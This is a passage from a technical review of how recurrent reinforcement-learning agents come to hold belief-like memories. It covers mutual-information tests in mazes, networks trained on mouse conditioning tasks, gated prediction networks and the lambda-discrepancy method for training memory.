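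The shorter deterministic maze also lets us check the estimator. An agent that walks straight to the treasure passes through 51 squares in each of two layouts, so the correct belief takes 102 values equally often, and the mutual information can't exceed log₂ 102, or 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5, so their memories held nearly all the information in the belief. In the longer maze they reached about 7.0 of a possible 7.66. The mountain has no such ceiling, because the mutual information would be infinite if a memory state determined a continuous belief exactly. We therefore can't tell from an estimate of 4 or 5 bits what share of the belief the network has recovered.

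### What five bits mean in the maze

An agent can play the deterministic maze perfectly with far less than the 5-bit threshold, which Lambrechts and colleagues interpret as the minimum that an optimal policy requires. It needs to remember whether the treasure is up or down, which is one bit, and to see whether it has reached the junction. A memory that held only the treasure's direction and the current observation would score about 1.3 bits.

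A higher score doesn't guarantee better play either. If the memory held a perfect count of squares but lost the treasure's direction, it would score about 5.7 bits, well above the threshold, yet the agent would take the wrong turn half the time. Most of the information in this belief is about position, and the treasure's direction, which matters most at the junction, is only one bit.

The networks probably store their position because they are learning values. The value of walking right is 4 × 0.98^50 at the start of the shorter corridor and grows by about 2% with each square, so a network has to count squares to predict it accurately. The threshold therefore describes how these networks solved the maze under Q-learning, and a network trained only to choose actions might have solved it with fewer bits. The researchers note that the Q-function generally requires a richer summary of the history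 than the optimal policy.

### Certain and uncertain beliefs

The clearest numbers come from the deterministic mazes, where there is no uncertainty to represent. The first observation reveals the layout and the agent's moves determine its position, so the correct belief always gives one state a probability of 1. A network that scores 6.5 bits has kept track of the state, which requires memory and counting but not weighing evidence. Allchin (2026) makes the same distinction in *When Does Reward Teach State?* about agents that act in hidden finite-state machines, writing that when the observed history fixes the state exactly, the task "is not POMDP belief-tracking".

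In the maze with random moves, the agent is uncertain about its position, but this has little effect on what it should do. Walking right is best on every corridor square, and the agent can see when it has reached the end of the corridor. How spread out the belief is matters only for predicting values, and even a good single estimate of position would make those predictions fairly accurate.

The mountain is a better test because the best direction depends on where the agent is and which way it is facing. An agent that is unsure of its orientation has to combine several noisy readings before it can climb reliably. But the mutual information doesn't show which features of the belief the memory contains. A network that stored only the most likely position would still have high mutual information with the belief, because that position varies a great deal from moment to moment. Showing that a network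 represents uncertainty would require comparing histories with the same best guess but different degrees of confidence, and Lambrechts and colleagues don't report such a comparison. *Echo of Bayes* comes closer to testing this because its probes reconstruct the belief distributions themselves.

### Beliefs that don't affect reward

The researchers added either one or four irrelevant variables to the maze and the mountain to test whether networks drop beliefs that an optimal agent can ignore, like the one about the tiger's age. Each variable starts at a random value and changes by a random amount at each time step, and the agent receives a noisy reading of it.

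With the GRU, information about the relevant belief rose during training in both tasks, while information about the irrelevant belief fell. In the maze, both kept changing long after the agent had reached the best return. The other cell types mostly behaved the same way, except for the BRC in the maze. Its information about irrelevant variables didn't fall even when there was only one such variable. With four, it failed to learn the task, and its information about the relevant belief didn't rise.

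The irrelevant beliefs were easy to hold. Once the filter for one of these variables settles down, its uncertainty stays constant and its best estimate is 62% of the new reading plus 38% of the old estimate. The last two readings therefore make up most of the belief. Because of the reservoir effect, even an untrained network can share a lot of information with such a belief. The fall in shared information during training suggests that the network learned to keep irrelevant inputs out of its memory, rather than learning a belief and then discarding it.

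The fading was also incomplete. In the maze with four irrelevant variables, the GRU's memory still shared more bits with the irrelevant belief than with the relevant one at the end of training. The researchers attribute this to the irrelevant variables' high entropy, since four random walks carry much more information than the agent's position. Comparing the number of bits for two beliefs therefore doesn't show which one is more important to the network. Whether each number rises or falls during training is more informative.

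A theory from control engineering could explain this selectivity. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, argue that a memory needs only the part of the belief that the best action depends on. They identify this part with the gradient of the value function, which measures how much the expected future cost would change if each feature of the state changed slightly. The gradient is zero for a variable that never affects cost or reward, so the memory would have nothing to store about it. Their experiments give the theory limited support as a description of ordinary training. They trained six cell types on reward alone to steady a simulated oscillating system. In five of the six, a linear probe predicted the gradient no better from the memory than from the system's true state. They didn't add irrelevant variables, so the theory's explanation for the fading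 remains untested.

### More random behaviour

The main results come from measuring each network's memory on histories produced by its own policy. This makes agents hard to compare, because better agents visit different states from worse ones. An agent that never gets past the first ten squares of the maze encounters at most 20 states, so its score can't exceed 4.3 bits even if its memory is perfect. This could explain part of the correlation between return and information.

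A further experiment with the GRU helps to rule this out as the whole explanation. Without changing the training, the researchers generated test histories by replacing between 0% and 100% of the agent's choices with random ones. Mutual information rose during training at every level of randomness. When all choices are random, the histories come from the same distribution throughout training, so the rise must come from some improvement in the memory itself, not from better agents reaching more of the world.

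The estimate rises whether training preserves information that would otherwise vanish or rearranges information already in the network into a form that F can find, so the rise doesn't show which happened. With unlimited numerical precision, the reservoir effect could give even an untrained network the maximum score. In practice, the traces of old inputs can become extremely faint. If the trace of the first observation halves at every step, after 50 steps it is less than a trillionth of its original size, too small for the output layer or the estimator to use.

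The estimates fell as the choices became more random. Lambrechts and colleagues conclude that the memory generalises "reasonably well" to unfamiliar histories, and credit this partly to the random exploration during training. But the amount of information in the correct belief also changes with the policy, so some of the drop may be unrelated to the quality of the memory.

### Does the information improve the agent's choices?

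Return and mutual information would be correlated even if neither affected the other, because both tend to rise with training. The correlations also use measurements from different stages of the same runs, which aren't independent. Comparing cell types at the same stage of training avoids this problem. In the longer maze, the MGU overtook the BRC in return after about 2,000 episodes, and it also overtook the BRC in mutual information. On both measures, the BRC was among the best cells in the shorter mazes and among the worst on the mountain with unknown orientation. These comparisons make it more plausible that the information affects return, though a cell that is easier to train on a task could improve on both measures for other reasons.

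An agent can also encode the state well and still act poorly. Allchin trained GRU agents on a set of tasks and used a linear probe to try to read each task's state from the network's activity. Among nine tasks where the agents clearly fell short of the best reward, the probe's accuracy ranged from 3 to 65 percentage points above always guessing the most common state. On one such task, Allchin edited the activity to change the encoded state and checked whether the agent switched to the action that suited the new state. It did so in 4% to 47% of cases across five training runs, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits of the same size. In two of the runs the edit worked no better than a random one, so being able to read the state with a probe did not guarantee that this edit would steer the agent.

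The T-Maze would suit an experiment of this kind. An experimenter could take two agents on the same corridor square, one with the treasure above and one with it below, and swap their memory states. If the agents rely on the stored direction, both should turn the wrong way at the junction. *MemJev* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which a model with a recurrent visual memory succeeded less often when its memory was replaced with one from another episode of the same task. Lambrechts and colleagues didn't intervene on their networks' memories. For future work, they suggest adding mutual information to the training objective, which could show whether more information about the belief leads to better returns.

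Mutual information doesn't depend on how the memory encodes the belief. The study therefore supports the claim that the memory contains much of the information in the belief, but it doesn't show whether a simple probe could read the belief or whether the network updates it as a Bayesian filter would. Lambrechts later describes the result more cautiously, saying that the networks learn representations "related to the belief".

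Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst also limit their conclusions to recurrent Q-learning. Their poster on the study, *Belief states of POMDPs and internal states of recurrent RL agents*, lists other learning algorithms as an open question. They expected similar results from methods that train a policy directly, since the value function of a policy approaches the optimal one as the policy improves. Some evidence comes from an LSTM trained with one such method to fly a simulated drone among other aircraft. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), linear probes recovered the drone's position and its distance from the nearest aircraft, along with information no longer in the current observation. However, these probes tested for facts about the situation, which a memory can contain without representing how likely they are to be true.

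## Networks trained on tasks from animal experiments

Neuroscientists use simple conditioning tasks to study how animals predict rewards. In some of these tasks, the animal can't be sure what state the world is in. The state changes within an episode, but the correct belief is still easy to calculate. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks only to predict future reward, using tasks from two experiments with mice. They then compared the networks' memories with the correct belief in three ways, including a test of how the memory changes over time.

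### Waiting for a reward that may not come

In the first experiment, a mouse smells an odour and gets a drop of liquid as a reward 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. At least 2 more seconds pass before the next odour. One version of the task always delivers the reward. The other omits it on 10% of trials without a signal, so a mouse still waiting can't tell whether the reward is late or isn't coming.

Hennig and colleagues divided time into steps of 0.2 seconds and described the world with 25 states, 14 for successive moments of waiting for a reward and 11 for the wait between trials. In the version with omissions, the belief that a reward is coming is 0.9 just after the odour. It falls to about 0.79 after 2 seconds without a reward, by which time nearly 60% of rewards would have arrived, and to zero after 2.8 seconds.

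The networks used temporal-difference learning, which resembles Q-learning but estimates one value at each step, the expected future reward discounted by γ, instead of one for every action. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between this estimate and the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next step:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V_{t+1} - \hat V_t .$$

The target is a single number, while the belief has 25 entries. The correct value is a weighted sum of those entries, $V_t = \sum_k V(k)\, b_t(k)$, so many different beliefs give the same value. A network only needs a memory that gives the right value now and at later steps. In this task, every odour resets the belief to one fixed starting point and every reward resets it to another, so the whole belief depends on which of the two came last and how long ago. As a shortcut, a network could store those two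 facts without weighing evidence.

For each version, the researchers trained 12 GRU networks with 50 units each. They compared the networks' prediction errors, δ, with recordings of dopamine neurons, whose activity resembles these errors. The neurons respond less to later rewards when rewards always come, but more when some rewards are missing, presumably because a late reward is then more surprising. The trained networks reproduced both patterns. Their prediction errors were nearly identical to those of a model that calculates the exact belief and learns only the value of each state.

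### Three tests of the memory

In the first test, a linear probe for the belief explained 0.61 of its variance after training in the version without omissions and 0.67 in the version with them. The same networks scored 0.38 and 0.41 before training, so random weights already gave about 60% of the final score. Training made the belief easier to read, but about a third of the variance remained unexplained. This may be partly because the belief behaves like a row of switches, one for each time step, while the networks' units responded over a range of delays that widened as time passed.

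For the second test, the researchers trained a decoder to predict the true state of the world from the network's memory. The decoder gave each of the 25 states a probability, and its score was the logarithm of the probability it gave the true state. The correct belief gets the best possible average score. Decoders on trained networks came close to that score and easily beat decoders on untrained ones. The decoders weren't fitted to the correct belief, but a decoder trained on this score learns to imitate it anyway, for the same reason that Ortega and colleagues' prediction networks do.

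In the third test, which concerned dynamics, Hennig and colleagues looked for each network's fixed points by running it without input until its memory stopped changing. In the version with omissions, the correct belief has one fixed point, where the agent is sure it is between trials. In the version without omissions, a missing reward is impossible, so Bayes' rule doesn't define the belief after one, and either one or two fixed points would fit. All but two of the 24 networks had a single fixed point, and those two had learned the version without omissions. This agrees with the beliefs but is weak evidence, because any memory that fades without input ends up at a single fixed point.

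The time a network takes to return to its fixed point is more informative. The researchers started each network at its fixed point, gave it one odour and counted the steps until its memory returned. With omissions, the belief returns just after step 14, and most networks trained on that version returned soon afterwards. Every network trained without omissions took longer than every network trained with them. After a reward, the belief returns in about 10 steps, so a network with belief-like dynamics should take longer to return after an odour than after a reward. All the trained networks did, unlike the untrained ones.

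### Small networks and random networks

The researchers repeated the tests on networks with 2 to 100 units. They also built random networks in the style of reservoir computing, choosing the scale of the random weights carefully and training only the output weights. The table summarises the results for the version with omissions.

| Network | Value prediction | Linear readout of belief | Decoding of true state | Remembers odour longer than reward |
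|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, 50 units | Nearly exact | 0.67 | Near the ceiling | Yes |
| Trained, 2 units | Nearly exact | Much lower | Worse | Yes |
| Untrained, 50 units | Worse | 0.41 | Worse | No |
| Random with tuned scale | Almost as good as trained | Succeeds | Succeeds | No |

Networks with two units could predict value, so a network doesn't need a belief that a linear probe can read to do this. The probe was bound to do badly on these networks because weighted sums of two numbers can only fill a flat plane, and the 25-entry belief doesn't fit in one. The two units might still hold much of the belief in a curved form, since the whole belief depends on the last event and the time since. The small networks' lower scores therefore show that the belief was harder to read, but they don't show how much information was missing.

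The tuned random networks show the reservoir effect most strongly, because both probes succeeded on memories that training had not changed. These networks failed only the dynamics test. After an odour, the best of them took about 200 steps to return to rest, compared with 15 for the belief, and they took about as long after a reward. The two-unit networks passed the dynamics test but did badly on the other two. Passing it shows that training has fitted the memory to the timing of the task, but a network could do this by tracking little more than value. The case for a belief is strongest in the larger trained networks, which did well on all three tests.

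The second experiment added a longer-lasting unknown, whether the current block of five trials had small or large rewards. The mouse had to infer this from the rewards. A correct belief about the block should last through any length of silence, which requires two fixed points. One network that Hennig and colleagues examined closely seemed to have two, but in a long enough silence its memory of a large-reward block drifted into the resting state for small rewards. Its memories of the two kinds of block stayed distinct for up to 65 steps, the longest wait between trials in the training data. The network had learned an update rule that approximates the filter only over the range it was trained on.

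### Two inferences on different timescales

The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, uses a task in which mice have to infer both where a stimulus is and which side is currently more likely. On each trial a stimulus, often faint, appears on the left or right, and the mouse reports the side. For a block of 20 to 100 trials, 80% of the stimuli appear on one side, and then the favoured side switches without warning. A mouse that has worked out the favoured side can beat chance even when it does not see the stimulus.

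In *Reverse-engineering Recurrent Neural Network solutions to a hierarchical inference task for mice*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2020) trained a 50-unit network on a simulated version of the mouse task. At each step of a trial, the network received a noisy reading from each side and answered once it gave one side a probability above 0.9. It nearly matched the accuracy of a Bayesian observer that received the same readings and had to answer at the same moment. It fell further short of a Bayesian actor that chose when to answer, partly because the network answered too quickly when the stimulus was faint. The network also gave slightly too little weight to which side was favoured. With no visible stimulus, the actor was right 80% of the time when the stimulus was on the favoured side and 20% when it was on the other, while the network's accuracy was closer to 50% in both cases.

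Two directions in the network's memory accounted for 88.74% of the variance in its activity. The memory moved quickly along one direction within a trial, tracking the side of the stimulus, and slowly along the other over many trials, tracking the favoured side. A linear classifier identified the favoured side with 82.6% accuracy from all 50 units and 82.5% from these two directions alone. The memory's position along the slow direction, averaged over trials, closely followed the Bayesian observer's belief about the block.

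The match was looser on individual trials because the network couldn't keep its beliefs about the stimulus and the block separate. The Bayesian baselines wait until feedback reveals the true side of the stimulus, then update their block belief once. The network updated both beliefs at every step, and the directions that represented them were 73° apart rather than at a right angle. A reading that moved its stimulus belief to the right also moved its block belief to the right, about a fifth as far, so a strong stimulus on one trial changed the block belief too much. Between trials, the memory could rest almost anywhere along a line, which let it hold a graded belief about the block. This line tilted slightly towards the stimulus direction, so the overlap also helped the network by starting each new trial with a bias towards the favoured side.

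To expose the mechanism, Schaeffer and colleagues trained a two-unit network to copy the larger network's movements in these two directions. With s for the stimulus belief and c for the block belief, the copy follows

$$\begin{pmatrix} s_t \\ c_t \end{pmatrix} = \tanh\left[\begin{pmatrix} 0.54 & 0.31 \\ 0.19 & 0.84 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} s_{t-1} \\ c_{t-1} \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -0.19 & 0.20 & 0.005 \\ -0.04 & 0.04 & 0.021 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} o^L_t \\ o^R_t \\ r_t \end{pmatrix}\right].$$

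Here o^L and o^R are the left and right readings, and r is the feedback, which has almost no influence. The first matrix contains both timescales. For small values, which tanh barely changes, one mixture of s and c keeps about 97.5% of its size at each step, and another keeps only 40%.

The two-unit copy scored 86.87% on the task, slightly above the original's 85.50%. A two-unit network trained directly on the task failed to recognise blocks, even after four times as many training updates. Two units were enough to learn the odour task from scratch, but here training didn't find the solution without a larger network to copy. Extra units can therefore matter for learning an inference as well as for storing its result.

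The study describes the two directions as beliefs, but the Fiete Lab's later paper *Long overdue* (2021) describes the solutions as "not Bayesian but rather simple linear filters over time". Bayesian inference and a linear filter discount past evidence differently. Suppose the favoured side has a 2% chance of switching before each trial. A correct belief of 0.9 then drops to 0.884, and one of 0.999 drops to 0.979. In log-odds, the logarithm of b/(1 − b) for a belief b, the first shrinks by 8% and the second by 44%. A linear filter shrinks by the same percentage at every level of confidence. The difference has little effect on accuracy in this task, which is why behaviour alone didn't reveal it.

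Linear filters do worse on other tasks. In *Neural mechanisms of flexible perceptual inference*, Schwarcz, Bauer and colleagues (2025) used a task in which a mouse hears tones and silences and should lick only after the world has switched from an unsafe state to a safe one. The safe state always produces tones, but the unsafe state sometimes produces them too, at a rate that changes between blocks. A long run of tones could therefore mean that the world is safe or that misleading tones have become more common. Two separate linear filters overestimate the rate of misleading tones because they also count tones from the safe state.

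LSTM agents with 100 units, trained only on reward, outperformed such filters and came close to a Bayesian agent. Their output tracked how far the correct belief in safety was above or below the threshold for acting, with an R² of 0.82 across ten networks. One direction in memory tracked this margin, and a second tracked the rate of misleading tones. This is good evidence that the networks combined the two inferences, although the margin and the rate only summarize the joint belief over both unknowns.

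### An estimate and how certain it is

Foucault and Meyniel (2021), in *Gated recurrence enables simple and accurate sequence prediction*, tested whether networks track how certain an estimate is. For example, an estimate that an event has a 50% chance may rest on a hundred balanced observations or on none. Their networks predicted the next item in a sequence of zeros and ones. At each step, with probability 1/75, the chance of a one jumped to a new random value. The prediction needs only the average of the belief about this chance, but the next update also depends on how certain the belief is, because a new observation should change the prediction more when the belief is less certain.

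The researchers measured the effective learning rate by dividing the change in the prediction by the error that prompted it. If an agent predicts 0.5, sees a one and moves to 0.6, its effective learning rate is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The optimal rate rises after a suspected jump and then falls again, while the simplest rule for tracking a changing average uses a constant rate.

Foucault and Meyniel trained 20 GRU networks with just 11 units each. The networks averaged 99% on a scale where always answering 0.5 scores 0% and the Bayesian solution scores 100%. Their learning rates rose and fell at the right times and by nearly the right amounts. Although they were trained only to predict, a linear probe could recover the precision of the correct belief from their memory, with a median correlation of 0.82.

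That correlation could arise if precision simply varied with the prediction, so the researchers measured the mutual information between the prediction and the precision that the probe read. It was 0.7 in the GRUs, close to the optimal agent's 0.6, but 5.2 in networks without gates. Gates are multiplications that let a GRU's current state control how strongly inputs change it. The GRUs could hold the same prediction with different degrees of certainty. The study of maze and mountain agents lacked this comparison.

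They then edited the memory to change the precision without changing the current prediction. Lower precision led to a higher learning rate at the GRUs' next update, as the theory predicts. The same edit did not have this effect in networks that lacked gates, lacked connections between different units, or had random recurrent weights. Because the edit tests whether the stored precision has a causal role, these small networks provide some of the best evidence that a learned memory can use uncertainty as well as contain it.

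In a harder version, the chance of the next item depended on the current one, so there were two changing probabilities to track. The GRUs reached 98% of optimal. Linear probes recovered both estimates with correlations of 0.97, although only one matters for any single prediction. They recovered the precisions of those estimates less accurately, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.76. When the two probabilities always jumped together, evidence that one had changed also made the GRUs revise their estimate of the other, which they had not been observing. This revision barely affects the prediction score, and none of the stripped-down networks learned to make it.

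Architecture mattered much more than size here. In the simpler task, three gated units reached 99% of the performance of large GRUs. Networks without gates reached only 97.6% of optimal with 1,000 units, and by extrapolation would need more than 10,000 to match 11 gated units.

### Agents that update badly

In *Neurocomputational Underpinnings of Suboptimal Beliefs in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kumar, Manoogian and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained agents that would update poorly, as a model of schizophrenia. In their task, an unseen helicopter drops bags, and the agent moves a bucket to catch the next one. In one condition, the helicopter sometimes jumps to a new place, so the agent should move the bucket far after a surprising drop. In the other, the helicopter drifts slowly and some bags land at random, so the agent should ignore surprising drops. Patients in an earlier study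 tended to move too little in the first condition and too much in the second.

The researchers varied four settings, with 50 training runs for each value. The settings were how heavily the agent discounts later rewards, how strong its learning signal is, how often its memory is randomly reset, and how much experience it collects before each update. Heavy discounting, weak signals, frequent resets and short stretches of experience all made agents worse at distinguishing the two conditions. These agents also had fewer unstable fixed points, which are memory states that the agent moves away from after a small push.

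The link between fixed points and behaviour was weak. The correlations were between 0.1 and 0.2 for three of the settings, which accounts for at most 4% of the variation between agents, and near zero for memory resets. The comparison with 102 patients and 32 healthy people gave mixed results. Patients did move too little after the helicopter jumped, but their overreaction to random bags wasn't statistically significant in any of the three ranges of error the researchers examined.

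In this study, "beliefs" are the positions where agents put the bucket. Kumar and colleagues didn't compare the agents' memory with a Bayesian posterior, and they leave fitting Bayesian models to future work. Their results show how training settings can distort updating, but not whether the affected agents hold a wrong belief or act badly on a reasonable one.

### What the researchers conclude about brains

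Hennig and colleagues conclude that animals could predict reward well without a dedicated mechanism for calculating beliefs, and that dopamine recordings which fit a belief model don't establish that animals have such a mechanism. They describe their network as a generic model rather than a model of any brain region, but it suggests a way to test whether the cortex learns as their networks did. If it does, its response to an odour should last longer when rewards always come than when some are missing. If the cortex works more like a random reservoir, its response should be much the same in both cases.

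Foucault and Meyniel argue that brains have the ingredients for gated recurrence, but make no claim about how a brain would acquire the right connections. A single unit in their model might correspond to a whole brain area or to part of one neuron. They predict that if brains contain such networks, researchers should be able to decode both estimates and their precision from brain signals, and they note that some studies have already done this.

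Mice themselves may rely on approximations. *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (2025) reports that, in the International Brain Laboratory's task, a weighted average of a mouse's own recent choices explains its behaviour better than the Bayes-optimal estimate of the favoured side. Reward prediction may not train an animal's beliefs. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (2024) reports that mice updated their beliefs about which of two ports was more likely to give a reward, but that dopamine did not cause these updates. The researchers propose instead that recurrent networks in the cortex learn to infer the state of the world by predicting observations, while the basal ganglia, deeper in the brain, learn values and actions from the inferred state.

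## What deep reinforcement learning agents keep in learned memory

In the experiments so far, the researchers could calculate the correct belief and compare a network's memory with it. An agent learning to play a game can't make this comparison, because it doesn't know which states of the world are possible. But it can check whether its own value estimates agree with one another. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) turns this check into a training signal for memory. The signal favours memories that support accurate value estimates, and these memories may or may not contain beliefs.

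### Two values for the same observation

Suppose an agent sees a red or a blue cue, each half the time. It then passes through a corridor that looks the same in both cases, and gets a reward of 1 if the cue was red or 0 if it was blue. The agent has no memory and doesn't discount later rewards.

The agent can estimate the value of each cue in two ways. One-step temporal-difference learning adds the next reward to the estimated value of the next observation. The next observation is always the corridor, which is worth 0.5 on average, so both cues get a value of 0.5. The Monte Carlo method averages the total reward that followed each cue, which gives 1 for red and 0 for blue. The one-step method gets these values wrong because it treats the corridor as a complete description of the situation.

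If the agent carries one bit recording the colour of the cue, it can tell the two corridors apart and the methods agree.

| Situation | One-step value | Monte Carlo value | Either method, with one remembered bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cue | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue cue | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor after red | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Corridor after blue | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A setting called λ, between 0 and 1, blends the two methods. Let G⁽ⁿ⁾ be the sum of the next n rewards plus the estimated value of the observation that follows them. Then

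$$V^\lambda(o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[(1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \lambda^{n-1} G^{(n)} \,\Big|\, o\Big].$$

Setting λ to 0 gives the one-step method, and setting it to 1 gives Monte Carlo. If the corridor is one step long, the red cue is worth 0.5 + 0.5λ and the blue cue 0.5 − 0.5λ. Allen and colleagues define the λ-discrepancy as the size of the difference between the action values for two settings of λ. One version, which an agent can estimate from its own experience, is

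$$\Lambda = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{o,a}\big[\big(Q^{\lambda_1}(o,a) - Q^{\lambda_2}(o,a)\big)^2\big]}.$$

Here the agent spends half its time at the cues, where the two methods' value estimates differ by 0.5, and half in the corridor, where they agree, so Λ is about 0.35. In a T-Maze with rewards of 4 and −0.1, if the agent always goes up at the junction, Monte Carlo estimates the value of the "treasure is up" cue as 4, while the one-step method estimates it as 1.95.

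The gap between the two values of the red cue also shrinks gradually as memory improves. If the remembered bit is correct with probability q, the gap is 2q(1 − q), which is 0.5 for a useless bit, 0.32 for one that is 80% reliable and 0 for a perfect one. Gradient descent can therefore improve the memory in small steps, without anyone specifying what the agent should remember.

### Where the gap appears and where it doesn't

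Allen and colleagues proved two theorems about policies that use only the current observation. If every observation can come from only one state of the world, λ drops out of the formula for the values, and the gap is zero under every policy. The second theorem covers ambiguous observations. For a given problem and two different settings of λ, if the gap is non-zero under even one policy, it is non-zero under all policies except a set of measure zero, so a randomly chosen policy will almost certainly reveal it. The proof uses the fact that the values are analytic functions of the policy's probabilities, which are smooth functions that are zero either everywhere or almost nowhere.

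This leaves problems where observations are ambiguous but the gap is zero under every policy. A zero gap is sometimes correct because memory can't help. For example, if a coin is tossed out of the agent's sight just before the outcome, the history contains no information about how the coin landed.

In the researchers' Parity Check problem, the gap is zero even though memory would help. The agent sees red or blue, then pink or cyan, and then reaches a white junction. Going up is correct if the colours match (red with pink, or blue with cyan), and going down is correct otherwise. An agent that remembered both colours could always choose correctly. But given only one colour, up and down are equally likely to be correct, so both methods give every observation an expected return of zero.

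Such cases seem to be rare. Adding a "stay in place" action at one colour, or making some starting colours more likely than others, produces a gap under almost every policy. Giving the agent almost any random one-bit memory does too, because the bit breaks the symmetry.

The researchers first used the gap to train memories on seven small problems, including the T-Maze and the tiger problem. For each problem, they generated 100 random policies and kept the one with the largest gap. They then adjusted a memory with a few discrete settings for 20,000 steps to reduce the gap before training the policy to collect reward. The memories improved the agents' returns, measured on a scale from a random policy to the best policy based on the exact belief.

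### Closing the gap without the full belief

An agent that holds the full belief has no gap, because the belief contains everything in the history that matters for future rewards. But an agent can also close the gap with much less information. If the corridor is ten squares long, the full belief includes the agent's position, though the agent needs only the one bit about the cue, since every square after red is worth 1. If later rewards count for less, the agent also has to track its position, as in the T-Maze.

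Under a fixed policy, a memory closes the gap if it merges only histories with the same expected return. In principle it could store just one number, the expected return. But updating that number usually requires more information, as it did for the networks that Hennig and colleagues trained to predict reward. How much more depends on the policy, since information that doesn't affect returns under the current policy may affect them when the policy changes.

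The memory doesn't need to represent uncertainty either. If red leads to the reward only 85% of the time and blue only 15%, the same bit still closes the gap, and the value network supplies 0.85 or 0.15 from its weights. Probabilities become useful in memory when the agent has to combine several pieces of noisy evidence, as in the tiger problem, though a counter can replace them if the tiger doesn't move.

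### Training agents on larger games

For larger problems, Allen and colleagues added the gap to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method for training policies. A GRU supplied the memory state, and two small networks estimated its value using different settings of λ. Alongside the usual policy objective, training minimised

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(V^{\lambda_1} - V^{\lambda_2})^2\big] + (1-\beta)\,(L_1 + L_2),$$

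where L₁ and L₂ are the two networks' ordinary prediction errors and β sets the balance.

The prediction errors are necessary because the value networks receive only the GRU's memory state as input. If the GRU did not store the cue, its memory state would be the same after red and blue, both networks would predict 0.5, and the gap would disappear. But the Monte Carlo network would be wrong by 0.5 every time, and reducing that error requires the GRU to store the cue. The researchers acknowledge that their theorems describe fully converged values, while the agent compares estimates that are still changing. They leave open why the method works so well anyway.

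They tested it on four problems:

- **Battleship:** the agent fires at a 10 × 10 grid and learns only whether its last shot hit.
- **PacMan:** the agent senses nearby walls, food and ghosts, but not its own position.
- **RockSample, in two sizes:** the agent explores a grid with 11 or 15 rocks, using a noisy sensor to work out which are worth collecting.

On all four problems, agents trained with the extra objective learned faster and reached higher returns than ordinary PPO agents, with or without a GRU. The researchers averaged each result over 30 runs. In the larger RockSample, the ordinary agents learned to leave the map immediately for a reward of 10 and never improved on that. The second value network alone doesn't explain the difference, because agents with two value networks but no penalty on the gap never performed best in the search over settings. The best settings of λ were close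 to 0 or 1, where the gap is largest. On the small problems, ordinary recurrent PPO was already almost optimal.

These returns are good evidence that the agents' memories became more useful, but they don't show that the agents held beliefs. In RockSample, the reward is 10 for collecting a good rock and −10 for collecting a bad one, so the average reward for collecting is positive whenever the rock is more likely good than bad. An agent could do well by remembering whether the readings suggested each rock was good or bad, without a precise probability for each.

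In Battleship, a complete record of hits and misses is enough for optimal play. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares agents that see only the last result, agents that see the full record, and agents that also see where the ships are. An agent with good memory should be able to match the second group, but often not the third. The full record determines the belief about where the ships are, but the agent still has to calculate that belief, and a high score doesn't show whether its memory or its policy network does so.

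Higher returns don't always come from better memory. In simulated walking tasks, Tao and colleagues found that recurrent agents with only position readings often beat memoryless agents that saw the full state. The memory also doesn't have to be learned. *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (Wang, He and Jin, 2026) reports that agents with linear recurrent networks averaged 0.464 on 18 memory tasks when their recurrent weights were random and frozen, and 0.458 when those weights were trained. The paper attributes this to the reservoir effect. Frozen GRUs kept 89% of the trained GRUs' score.

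Allen and colleagues also reconstructed from the PacMan agents' memories which dots were still on the map, and the extra objective improved the reconstruction. That map is mostly a record of where the agent has been. Testing for a belief state would require reconstructing a probability distribution over the things the agent is unsure about, such as its own position.

### Belief distributions in trained memories

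*Echo of Bayes*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, hypothesizes that learned memory functions carry out approximate Bayesian inference. The researchers studied two environments in which they could see the state of the world but the agents couldn't. They probed the memory states of trained recurrent networks and reconstructed belief distributions that closely matched the correct ones in both. These reconstructions are more specific than the mutual information that Lambrechts and colleagues measured.

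The abstract gives few of the details needed to judge how strong this evidence is. It doesn't specify the environments, the training method, the type of probe, the measure of closeness or whether the researchers tested untrained networks. It mentions recent model-free algorithms for learning memory functions, but doesn't specify whether the λ-discrepancy was one of those used.

The measure of closeness matters because many environments leave an agent certain of the state most of the time. Suppose the correct belief is certain 95% of the time, and a probe is exactly right then but off by 0.4 the rest of the time. Its average error is only 0.02, even though it is wrong whenever the state is uncertain. A fair test would measure the error separately for uncertain moments.

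The result supports the claim that a probe can read the belief, but it doesn't establish the stronger hypothesis that the networks update their memories by approximate inference.

### What memory affects

In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) studied how memory influences an agent's decisions. They built ten Atari-style games, each with a fully observable and a partially observable version. The two versions share rules, actions and image size, so the same agent can play both. In the partially observable Battleship and MineSweeper, for example, each screen shows only the current square.

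Two of the researchers' tools compare scores. The "observability gap" is how much better an agent with memory does when it can see everything. The "memory bias" is how much adding memory changes the score in the fully observable version, where memory isn't needed. The score of an agent with memory in the partially observable game is then

$$\text{memoryless score with full view} + \text{memory bias} - \text{observability gap}.$$

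In the hard version of Battleship, a memoryless agent scored 0.50 with the full view and 0.07 with the partial view. An agent with a linear recurrent memory scored 0.47 with the full view and 0.60 with the partial view. Its memory bias (its full-view score minus the memoryless agent's) was −0.03, and its observability gap (its full-view score minus its partial-view score) was −0.13. Memory clearly helped with the partial view, but the agent with memory also did better with the partial view than with the full view, which must be due to how it learned rather than the information available.

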